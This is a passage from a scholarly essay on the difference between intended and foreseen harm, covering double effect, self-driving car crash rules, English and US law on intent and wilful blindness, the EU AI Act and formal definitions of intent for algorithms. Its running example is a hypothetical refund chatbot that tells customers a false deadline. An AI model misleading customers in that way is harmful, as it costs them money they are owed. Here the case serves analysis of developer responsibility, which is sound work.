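All this assumes that we can say what a person's plan contains. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett questioned this in his Tanner Lectures, *Morality and Consequences*. He pointed out that to frighten the enemy, the terror bomber only needs people to keep believing until the war is over that the civilians are dead. If the civilians all came back to life the day after the surrender, the bomber's plan would still have worked. It seems to follow that he intends only that they appear dead, and that their actual deaths are a side effect, as they are for the tactical bomber.

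Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, discusses an older example from the English philosopher Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They could claim, absurdly, that they intend only to blow him out of the way and merely foresee his death. Edward Briney could similarly have claimed that he wanted the shotgun in his farmhouse only to stop the intruder, and that the injury to Katko's leg was just how that happened.

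Even version A, which looked like the clearest case of designed deception, can be disputed. The company needs customers to believe that their refund period has ended, but it doesn't need that belief to be false. If the period really had ended, the customers would still have gone away and the company would have been just as pleased. So a clever lawyer could argue that the company aimed at the belief and merely foresaw that it was false.

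Some of these moves have a simple answer, which *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives for Bennett's case. The bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so the killing is his chosen means, even if the appearance would have been enough. Likewise, a false statement is the company's chosen means of making a customer with three weeks left believe that her time is up. But this answer doesn't work for the man in the cave. His death isn't how the others clear the exit, since the explosion would clear it even if he survived.

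The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose punishment device came up earlier, asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to serve the agent's purpose, and whether the victim is harmed as a result, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. He called this kind of involvement direct agency. The terror bomber and the people in the cave both exercise it, even if they say they don't intend anyone's death, because they need the civilians or the fat man to be caught in the explosion. The tactical bomber does not, because he doesn't need anyone to be near the factory. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but that it takes a larger benefit to justify it than it does to justify harm caused without it.

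Quinn's test makes a stronger case against Priya than Bratman's does. She wants customers to talk to the assistant and leave without their money, and leaving without it is how they lose out. This is true even if she doesn't know about the false sentence. But the test may also count against the company in version C, which wants customers to use the assistant too, and 200 of them a year are worse off for having used it. Whether this is direct agency depends on whether we say the company wanted them to get an answer or a correct answer, so the test still requires the choice between descriptions that Quinn hoped to avoid.

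Quinn's version also has a drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Defenders of double effect have traditionally said that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends only foresees his own death. But under Quinn's test, he involves himself directly. The philosopher Shelly Kagan observed that if somebody else had pushed him onto the grenade, nobody would call his death a side effect. If the heroic act is still permissible, it must be for some reason other than being indirect.

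FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, defends the original distinction. Bennett and others had objected that if it can be used to excuse the tactical bomber, it can be used equally well to excuse the terror bomber. FitzPatrick replies that some effects are too closely tied to the means to be separated from them. A man's death consists in his being blown to pieces, and is not a later event caused by it. By contrast, the destruction of a factory and the deaths of the people next door are separate events, even if one is certain to cause the other.

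FitzPatrick's test deals well with version A. Telling a customer with three weeks left that her time is up just is telling her something false, so the company can't aim at the statement and merely foresee its falsehood. The test doesn't settle Priya's case. Refund payments can fall because the shop sells better shoes, so lower payments don't consist in anyone being misled. The test may therefore let off a manager who aims at a number and doesn't ask how the system reaches it. The encyclopedia concludes that the problem of closeness has no clear solution so far.

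### Does the intention make any difference?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to examine people's intentions to find out what they may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked us to imagine a pilot who wants to know whether he may drop his bombs. She thought it would be very odd to tell him to look inward for his intention, because he needs to know what the target is, who will die and what the raid will achieve. T. M. Scanlon agreed that intentions don't usually settle whether an act is permissible. But he thought they bear on what the act means and how far we should blame the person for it, because a person's reasons show their attitude to the people they affect.

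A regulator deciding whether Clara's and Martin's assistants may stay in service doesn't need to know what either of them intended, since the assistants mislead the same number of people and need the same repair. Their customers may still care. Clara's customers have learned that somebody wanted to deceive them, so they have reason to distrust her company about delivery charges too. Intention also helps predict what people will do next. If the regulator orders both companies to remove the false deadline, Martin will probably just remove it, while Clara may look for another sentence that has the same effect.

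Defenders of double effect reply that most people remain convinced that terror bombing is wrong even when a tactical raid with the same death toll would be permissible. If intention doesn't explain this, critics need another explanation. One awkward possibility is that people see intention because they disapprove of the act, rather than the reverse. The encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If a man diverted a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman, many people would say that he meant to kill the workman, though they wouldn't say so if he had diverted the same trolley onto the same track to save five lives. Jurors who find Martin's conduct contemptible might likewise call the false deadline intentional because they are angry, and only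 then look for evidence of a plan.

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, double effect is a poor guide to what a developer may release. Its distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects is still useful, because courts and customers also want to know what the developer was trying to do.

### Deciding in advance whom a car will hit

Engineers who write crash algorithms, the instructions a self-driving car follows when it can't avoid a collision, have to think about killing people years before it happens. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) imagine a heavy truck swerving into the path of a self-driving car with five passengers. The passengers will die unless the car turns onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian.

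Many writers have compared such cases to the trolley problem. In its best-known form, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do this, but that he may not push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Double effect offers an explanation, because only the man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley. The pedestrian is like the man on the side track, since the passengers would be just as safe if he jumped clear, and the engineers would be relieved. By Bratman's marks, the swerve is a designed outcome and the death is not.

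Nyholm and Smids think the comparison misleads in other ways. A driver who meets the truck decides alone and in a split second. With a self-driving car, engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens make the morally important decision at the planning stage, where they can take as long as they like and consider whatever they think relevant. They also have to weigh risks, while the bystander at the switch knows what will happen. Many people who would refuse to swerve if the pedestrian were sure to die might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five passengers. But a rule that carries a 1% risk each time will kill about ten people if cars follow it a thousand times.

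Planning ahead removes some excuses, though it doesn't turn a side effect into an aim. As Davnall (2019) notes in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the law is lenient with drivers in emergencies because they have no time to think, whereas designers have plenty. A driver may honestly say that she never saw the pedestrian, but a team that has written a rule for swerving onto pavements can't say that it never thought of pedestrians. Walzer's requirement that people look for less harmful alternatives also applies more strongly to designers, who have months to look.

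*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, told an interviewer at a Paris motor show in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. Such a rule aims to protect the occupants, not to hit anyone else. It would still be impermissible under double effect if "always" meant killing three pedestrians to spare a passenger a broken wrist, because the benefit would be too small to justify the harm.

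The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio tried to avoid disagreements about moral theory by starting from the legal defence of necessity, which sometimes allows people to cause one harm to prevent another. English law has been very reluctant to extend it to killing. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a dying companion. In 2000 the Court of Appeal gave surgeons permission to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill one. But that twin was draining her sister's strength, and both would otherwise have died within months. Santoni de Sio concluded that manufacturers may program cars to damage property in order to save people, but apparently not to hit people whom the accident would otherwise have left alone.

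That conclusion is hard to reconcile with double effect. If the law forbids only intentional killing in the narrow sense of aiming at a death, a rule that makes the car swerve towards the pedestrian doesn't break it. Santoni de Sio imagines a programmer who argues similarly that she could not have aimed at anyone because she had no idea who would be there. He thinks this might clear her of intentional murder but not of manslaughter. (Some legal systems also let a court find intent where a death was virtually certain.) His ban seems to depend more on the pedestrian's right to be left out of the accident, which the swerve infringes whether or not anyone aimed at his death. He turned to the law to win agreement from people who start with different moral principles, but *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* disputes that his approach can do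 this.

Real cars may seldom face such a choice. Davnall argues that a car that can't stop in time should nearly always brake hard in a straight line, because a sharp swerve risks losing control and the car lacks enough information about its surroundings to justify that risk. Her argument covers only collisions involving a single vehicle. The debate continues, though. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair insist that the public must decide whom such cars save and whom they kill.

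Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, raise the more basic objection that engineers don't write much of a car's behaviour as rules. They train the car by showing it many situations and marking which responses are good. Teaching it what to do in a rare dilemma means adding such dilemmas to the training data, which may make it worse at ordinary driving. Suppose a fleet would meet ten dilemmas a year, and special training would save four lives in each but cause sixty extra deaths a year in ordinary traffic. Engineers who want to save as many lives as possible should then leave the dilemmas out, even if a car sometimes hits five people when it could have hit one.

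Those engineers follow their principle deliberately, and people die whom they would have saved by following the verdict on a trolley case. But they didn't design the car to hit the five, since nothing in their plan depends on it and they would gladly accept a car that did better. Developers who train a car can't always say the same. Basl and Behrends point out that a team can also put a dilemma into the training set and mark one response as desirable. Labelling "turn towards the pedestrian" as correct leaves about as good a record of a choice as the line of code in version A.

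## Does knowing that harm will follow amount to intending it?

By Bratman's marks, engineers who leave rare dilemmas out of a car's training do not intend the resulting deaths, even if they are sure that some will occur. The same reasoning implies that someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money does not intend to kill the people on board. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses this example, which comes from the Law Commission, the body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. In Ashton's version, the bomber owns the plane and knows that the passengers and crew will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off, but their deaths bring in no money. If everybody on board escaped by parachute, the owner would still collect the insurance and might even be relieved.

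Few people would accept "I only wanted the insurance" as an answer to a murder charge. But murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. A court can therefore convict the owner only by relying on oblique intent, which counts knowing that the deaths were virtually certain as intending them.

Oblique intent may also be easier to prove, since Ashton points out that it can be defined without reference to what the person wanted. An investigator needs only the test report to show that Clara and Martin, the two managers who released identical assistants for different reasons, both knew what the assistant was telling customers. Showing that their reasons differed requires evidence of their plans, such as discussions about how to word the deadline.

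### How certain is certain enough?

English lawyers answer this question using *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Under that ruling, jurors may not find the intention for murder unless they feel sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated this. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died of a fractured skull. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter because that phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

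The judges had taken nearly forty years to reach that position. In a case reported in 1961, a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to the car and killed him. The Lords held that the driver was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Parliament reversed that rule in 1967. Later, a woman burned down the house of her rival in love, killing the rival's children. The three judges who upheld her murder conviction each gave a different standard: that death or serious injury was highly probable, that it was probable, or that there was a serious risk of it. Then two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver who was taking another miner to work. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger.

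This standard is demanding, and the House of Lords accepted that some people who kill would not be guilty of murder under it. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team probably didn't foresee that death as virtually certain. The Lords thought manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence, was enough for such cases.

A developer would meet the test only if the harm was certain and the developer appreciated that it was. If the managers in version B never saw the 8% figure, they did not appreciate that harm was certain, even though it was. If they wrongly believed that a harmless assistant was misleading thousands of people, they would have the guilty mind, but the harm would not be certain.

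### Is certainty intent, or only evidence of it?

*Woollin* left this unclear. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, wrote that under the test a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result", which makes such foresight a kind of intention. But the direction that judges read to juries only bars jurors from finding intention without that foresight. It leaves open whether jurors who are sure the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain could still decline to find intention.

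In 2003 the Court of Appeal considered the case of two young men who had helped to throw a student off a bridge into a river after he said that he couldn't swim. According to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the court held that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law. The trial judge had therefore gone too far in telling jurors that they could treat intent as proved once they were satisfied that each defendant appreciated the virtual certainty of death. On this view, foreseeing a virtually certain death is very strong evidence of intending it, but the jury must still decide whether the defendant did intend it. A jury could therefore find that the surgeons who separated the conjoined twins never intended the weaker twin's death. If such foresight were itself intention, the surgeons would have intended the death and needed a separate defence.

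The Law Commission drafted a statutory clause under which a person intends a result if he knows that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" were he to succeed in his purpose. Ashton illustrates the condition about success with a bomb that has a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, so a test of virtual certainty alone might clear the owner. But he knows they will die if his plan works, so under the draft clause he intends their deaths. That seems right, since a man who shoots at a distant enemy intends to kill him even if he expects to miss. Similarly, Martin might give his fraud detector only a one in ten chance of working, but if he knows that a working detector will also turn away honest customers, then under the clause he intends to turn them away.

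The *Model Penal Code* avoids the argument by treating practical certainty as a separate mental state, knowledge, ranked just below purpose. Either is enough for murder, so the owner of the plane is guilty in a US state that follows the Code, whether or not the deaths count as intended. Other offences require purpose. The Code's version of theft by deception, for instance, covers people who purposely create a false impression, which seems to fit Clara but not Martin. The US Supreme Court has drawn a similar line in copyright law, ruling that knowledge of infringement is not intent. The American approach is clearer, because a court can say exactly what Martin knew without deciding whether that knowledge counts as intent.

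### When a certain result is an intended one

American tort law, which covers wrongs that people can sue over, can treat knowing that harm will follow as intending it. In *Garratt v Dailey*, a 1955 Washington State case, a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The court held that he could be liable for battery, an intentional tort, if he was substantially certain that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he had no wish to hurt her.

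The American Law Institute, which also wrote the Model Penal Code, put the rule into its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A torts casebook from CALI, a non-profit that publishes law teaching materials, reproduces the definition. A person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result." The casebook adds that most intentional torts don't require a person to intend the particular injury that happened, so the boy did not need to foresee a broken hip.

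Without any limit, this definition would make nearly all large businesses intentional wrongdoers. A carmaker that sells a million cars is certain that some of them will be in fatal crashes. The Restatement's comments therefore suggest confining the rule to cases where the defendant knows the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small class of people in one area. This limit works well in the garden chair case, but it is harder to apply to an online service, whose customers are not in one area and may number in the millions.

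### One chat or a year of chats

Version C of the refund assistant shows why some limit is necessary. Its error turns up in 1 chat in 5,000, so each customer has a 0.02% chance of hearing the false deadline. If errors strike independently, the chance that all of a year's million chats go right is 0.9998 to the millionth power, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The number of misled customers will average 200 a year, and in most years it will be between 170 and 230.

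So whether the company "knows" it will mislead someone depends on how much of its conduct we count. The table shows the chance that at least one customer hears the false deadline.

| What the company did | Chats | Version B (8%) | Version C (0.02%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered one customer | 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| Ran the assistant for an hour | 114 | 99.99% | 2.3% |
| Ran it for a day | 2,740 | Virtually 100% | 42% |
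| Ran it for a week | 19,200 | Virtually 100% | 98% |
| Ran it for a year | 1,000,000 | Virtually 100% | Virtually 100% |

The rows differ only in the length of time they cover. The English test refers to the defendant's actions and the Model Penal Code to his conduct, and neither term specifies whether a court should consider a single chat or a whole year. A prosecutor would describe the year and a defence lawyer the single chat. Over a single chat, the result is far from certain even for the company in version B, since any given customer will probably get the right answer. The result is certain on every row only in version A.

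The yearly description would also make too many harms intentional. Everyone who develops a language model knows that it will sometimes be wrong and that, with enough users, someone will be harmed by relying on a wrong answer. If knowing this amounted to intending it, every such developer would intend to mislead people, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish Clara from a company that had done its best.

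Kenneth Simons, an American legal scholar, distinguishes individualized knowledge that an act will almost certainly harm a particular victim from statistical knowledge that an activity, or a long series of acts, will almost certainly harm somebody. He argues that acting with statistical knowledge is ordinarily much less culpable. A builder who goes ahead with a large and worthwhile project may be sure from accident figures that some worker will die. Going ahead knowing that one particular worker will die is far worse, although the number of deaths is the same. Simons thinks there is an especially strict moral rule against knowingly imposing a very high risk on one person.

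Scale gives another reason to agree with him. Suppose a small shop uses the version C assistant for 5,000 chats a year. It expects to mislead one customer on average and has a 63% chance of misleading at least one, so it isn't certain of harming anybody. The big company bought the same software and took the same care, and it is certain of harming somebody only because it has more customers. It would be strange if a shop's harm changed from careless to deliberate just because the shop grew.

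The victim's anonymity can't be what makes the difference, though, because the owner of the plane may not know who has bought a ticket, only that everyone on board is very likely to die. Spreading the risk doesn't always make the difference either. Suppose a man puts one poisoned bottle among ten thousand in a warehouse, to win a bet that he can get past the guards, and knows that nobody will check the bottles before they are sold. Each buyer's risk is 0.01%, half the risk in version C, but hardly anyone would describe him as merely running a statistical risk. One reason may be that he did a single act that was practically certain to kill, while no single chat in version C is likely to hurt anybody. Another is that the chats benefit the customers, while the poisoned bottle benefits nobody. These differences make the man worse than the company, but they don't come from the probabilities, so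 it is doubtful that any rule about certainty can sort the cases unless it also takes account of why the person took the risk.

The Restatement's limit can also reverse the order we might expect. Say the assistant is accurate for everybody except twelve people who bought from a branch that has since closed, and the company knows that it will give every one of them the false deadline. Twelve is far fewer than 200, but the company now knows who the victims are. (The Restatement's definition concerns physical and emotional harm, so forty dollars wouldn't qualify. If the shop were a pharmacy and the false sentence were about a dose, it might.)

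A builder can't find out in advance who will fall, but the company could list each morning the people whom the assistant misled the day before, by comparing its log of every chat with its record of every order. In version B, the list would have about 220 names. The company's statistical knowledge at release can therefore become individualized knowledge within a day, and if it reads the list and does not write to the customers, it can no longer say that it doesn't know whom it is harming.

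### The developer who would rather not know

A company might respond by not making the list. Courts deal with this kind of avoidance through the doctrine of wilful blindness, and the usual modern statement of it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances*. Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, and the question was whether it knew that its customers were infringing SEB's patent when they resold the copies.

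Pentalpha hadn't been explicitly told of the patent. But it had copied everything except the fryer's cosmetic features, working from a model sold overseas, which it knew would carry no US patent markings. It then asked an attorney to check whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning that the product was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court found this more than enough for a jury to conclude that Pentalpha had deliberately avoided learning of the patent, and treated it as having known.

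Under the test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The Court chose these two requirements so that wilful blindness would require much more than recklessness or negligence. A developer who never suspected a problem does not meet the first requirement, even if that was foolish. One who suspected a problem but ran only a small test because money was short probably does not meet the second.

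A developer that told its testers to skip questions about deadlines, or sent complaints to a mailbox that nobody opens, would be doing the equivalent of hiding the copied fryer from the attorney. The fault in version B is so common that staying ignorant of it takes some effort. Twenty test chats have an 81% chance of turning up at least one false deadline, and fifty have a 98% chance. In version C, a company could run a thousand honest tests without finding the fault.

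Wilful blindness does not establish purpose. It puts the company where it would have been if it had looked, which in version B is the position of managers who have read the report. Whether those managers intended the result still depends on how certain they were that it would follow, and Martin's refusal to open an envelope does not give him Clara's purpose. The doctrine's scope is also somewhat uncertain. The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule, that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise, but it applies to the existence of facts. The rule could therefore cover the fact that an assistant misstates deadlines, but a customer's loss of forty dollars next month is a result, for which the Code requires practical certainty.

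### The chairman who didn't care

Judges can define intention, but jurors bring their own understanding of the word. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) tested that understanding on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the program helps the environment.

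In both stories the chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it. But 82% of readers of the harm story said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of readers of the help story said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire.

If "intentionally" described only what was in the chairman's mind, the two figures should have been about the same. Knobe attributed the gap to moral disapproval, but other philosophers have accepted the result and disputed his explanation. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspected that people avoid saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally because it would sound like excusing him.

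Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argued that morality may have nothing to do with why people call the harm intentional. They regard the harm as a cost that the chairman accepts in return for a profit, and they think we take on costs intentionally. Machery tested this with a morally neutral case, in which a man buys a smoothie. When the man learned that his drink now cost a dollar more and bought it anyway, nearly everyone said he had paid the extra dollar intentionally. When he learned that it came with a free cup, which he didn't care about, fewer than half said he had got the cup intentionally.

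Knobe later explained the result by what we expect of people. We expect them to want to help the environment and to be reluctant to harm it, so an indifferent chairman seems to lean towards harming it and away from helping it. Another objection is that some of the 82% may have been reacting to details that Knobe's summary of the case leaves out. The summary describes a chairman who merely believes that there will be a side effect, but the people in the park read that a subordinate told him about it and that he said aloud that he didn't care.

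The explanations have similar implications for someone in Martin's position. His false deadline is also a downside he accepted and something a decent manager would be reluctant to cause, so even jurors who aren't angry with him may be inclined to call it intentional. Because the English direction permits jurors to find intention but doesn't require it, that inclination could affect their verdict. It could also vary between juries, because later survey research found that the size of the gap varies with people's gender, migration status and whether they hold a managerial position. However, the people in the park were asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, not whether he *intended* to harm it. People can say yes to the first question and hesitate over the second, as with the man who goes on pumping poisoned water.

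### Foreseeable and intended in the EU's ban on manipulation

Lawmakers can blur the same distinction when they draft a statute. The European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The word "purposefully" suggests direct intent, but "or the effect" suggests that intent doesn't matter, and "reasonably likely" is wording associated with negligence.

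The slide is easier to see in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it. They state that a company need not have intended the harm, and that an intention to distort behaviour should not be presumed where the distortion came from factors outside the system that the company could not control, which they describe as factors that may not be reasonably foreseeable. Critics object that this apparently allows intention to be presumed where the distortion was foreseeable. In the Model Penal Code's ranking of mental states, that could move a company straight from negligence, the lowest, to purpose, the highest.

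There is a reasonable case for banning effects openly, but it gives no reason to call them intended. EU competition law has long prohibited agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition, and a cartel's victims are no better off if the cartel was an accident. A regulator who wants a harmful product off the market has little need to know its maker's motives. Calling the effect intended can do damage if the label is repeated in a fraud case against the company or in a newspaper. The wording also makes version B hard to classify. The effect is there, but it is unclear whether a sentence that nobody wrote is a "purposefully" deceptive technique.

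Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries, conversely, that the Act will catch too little. Chatbots that offer something like therapy may reinforce a person's low mood over weeks or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. In one case a chatbot gave weight-loss advice to a user who already had an eating disorder. Krook also argues that companies can readily foresee such problems, and mentions the thousands of hours Meta spent testing its celebrity chatbots before launch. If foresight were enough for intention, that testing would be evidence against Meta, while a rival that had tested less would leave investigators with less evidence.

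Krook's cases do differ from the refund assistant in a way that affects what a company can claim not to know. The million refund chats are spread across a great many people, most of whom use the assistant once. A lonely user's thousand conversations all involve the same person, so the small risks in each add up for that person, and the company has their name and a full record of what its chatbot told them.

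## Can a formal test tell an intended outcome from a side effect?

Jurors and lawmakers can disagree about whether somebody intended a harm even when they agree on every fact. Several computer scientists have tried to settle such questions with definitions exact enough to calculate with, and most of them start from the same idea. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends to make them grow. If the watering also wets the path, the wet path is a side effect, because she would still water the plants if the path were going to get wet anyway.

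### Holding the result fixed

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses this idea mathematically. It describes an agent, meaning whoever or whatever acts, by a causal model of how the relevant variables depend on one another, probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that scores each possible outcome by how much the agent likes it. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those scores weighted by probability.

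The agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing act a if, once we fix O at the value a would give it, some other act a′ is at least as good. In symbols, with EU for expected utility:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at its value under a)

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis intends Rufus's death because he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He doesn't intend Sibella's because he would still plant it if she were going to die anyway.

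Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test would therefore wrongly find that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead allow several outcomes to be fixed at once and look for the smallest set that removes his reason to act. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

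### The refund assistant in dollars

The same test can be applied to a developer as well as a machine. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) does something similar by treating an outcome as intentional if an algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome.

Suppose the company behind the refund assistant cares only about money, and each false deadline saves it $16 on average, as before. In version A, a truthful assistant would cost nothing extra, because the programmer only has to type the right date. In versions B and C, the truthful alternative adds a check against the shop's records, which costs $50,000 a year. In version C, the company expects no errors. The table shows what the company expects to gain or lose in a year, compared with telling every customer the truth at no extra cost.

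| Version | This assistant | Truthful alternative | Truthful alternative, with refund payments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $16,000,000 | $0 | $16,000,000 |
| B | $1,280,000 | −$50,000 | $1,230,000 |
| C | $0 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

In version A, the company would have no reason to prefer the lying assistant if refund payments were low either way, so it intends to lower them. In version B, it would still prefer its own assistant by $50,000, so the simple test wrongly finds no intent to lower refunds, even though the false deadlines earn the company $1.28 million. Like Louis with two targets, the company has two reasons, and the test has to account for both at once. If refund payments were low anyway and the check were free, the truthful alternative would be just as good. Neither change alone would make it so, and the company therefore intends both to lower refunds and to avoid paying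 for the check. In version C, a free check alone would make the alternative just as good, so lowering refunds is not among the company's reasons.

The same calculation applies to the customers' belief in the false deadline in versions A and B. If customers would believe it whatever the assistant told them, the company would lose nothing by switching to a truthful assistant, assuming the check in version B is free. If the company knows this, it intends the false belief as a means.

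### Who chooses the numbers?

These answers match most people's, but they depend heavily on the payoffs, as Clara and Martin show. Both of their companies save $1.28 million through false deadlines, and the companies' accounts might be identical. Clara wants that money, so her payoffs are those of version B. Martin wants to stop fraud, which he values at, say, $2 million, and he gives no value to money from misled customers. His assistant is worth $2 million to him, and a checked one would be worth $1.95 million. If the check were free, the two would be worth the same to him, so he intends only to avoid the cost of the check. The formula separates the two managers only because we entered different values for them, and a court would be trying to find out those values.

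A tiny gain can also change the result. Suppose the company in version C learns that its assistant makes 200 errors a year, which save it $3,200, and keeps the assistant because the check costs far more. Even if the check were free, the company would prefer its own assistant because of the savings, so by this test it intends to lower refunds. But if handling the complaints cost it $5,000 a year, the errors would lose it money overall. It would then accept a free check, and the test would give the opposite result. It is hard to believe that a company's intent depends on the cost of handling complaints.

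The result also depends on which alternatives the test considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the agent's act only with a "reference set" of other acts. A defence lawyer for the company in version B might compare the release only with having no assistant. Suppose the assistant saves $5 million in staff costs, costs $1.5 million to run and gains $1.28 million from false deadlines, for a net benefit of $4.78 million. If the company could save the staff costs without an assistant, it would have $5 million and would be better off not releasing one. The staff savings alone therefore explain the release, and the test does not count the lower refunds as intended. It does count them if we add the truthful assistant to the comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this by suggesting that the set may include the act that society regards as the moral one. That is sensible, but somebody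 must then make a moral judgement before applying the test.

The tests also inherit the problem of closeness. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still kill the five people unless it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death, whereas with one variable for both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. In version A, separate variables for the customer's belief and for its being false would mean that the company intended the belief but not its falsity.

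A company may not have a utility function. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat a group as one agent when they discuss the blame due to fishermen who together exhaust their fishing grounds. But suppose three managers vote on whether to release the assistant, add the check or postpone. The finance manager ranks the options in that order. The engineer ranks adding the check first, postponing second and releasing last. The lawyer ranks postponing first, releasing second and adding the check last. By two votes to one, the managers prefer releasing to adding the check, adding the check to postponing, and postponing to releasing. No utility function can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle.

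### Reasons, beliefs and circumstances

Ward and colleagues keep the central idea but find a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply it. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. To handle this case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends only the best result it considers possible. Ward and colleagues test this on a video app whose algorithm gains whenever the user watches. The algorithm does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't bring about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in that case. Likewise, a company that expected to save between $1.2 million and $1.4 million would intend only the $1.4 million.

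Ward and colleagues instead define intention for particular settings, meaning circumstances outside the agent's control. They compare the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂, fixing the outcomes Y only in a set of settings W:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as under π in settings W]

U is utility, E is expected value, and Y and W must be as small as possible. Under these conditions, an agent can provably cause intentionally only what it believes it can influence.

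This precision gives an odd result for the refund assistant. On the earlier figures, the false sentence in version A stops only 400,000 of the million customers from collecting their money. It changes nothing the company values in the other 600,000 chats, so those drop out of W. Taken strictly, the test implies that the company intentionally misleads only the 400,000, although one rule sends everyone the same words.

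Their definition deals better with mistaken beliefs because it uses the agent's own causal model. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, since he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues also show that if we draw the model as a diagram, an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path of arrows from the decision to something the agent values. Priya, the manager who watches only total refund payments, has no arrow in her diagram from false deadlines to lower payments until the engineer explains how the training works.

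### Definitions from criminal law

Hal Ashton, who extended these tests to the case of a man who bombs his own plane, also drew up definitions of intent from legal sources, because he thought they would protect programmers better than definitions from psychology. His *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) lists ten things an agent needs before it can intend anything, including a causal model, plans and aims, and twelve conditions that a good definition should meet. For example, an intended result need not be likely, any necessary means to it is also intended, and the agent's intent doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

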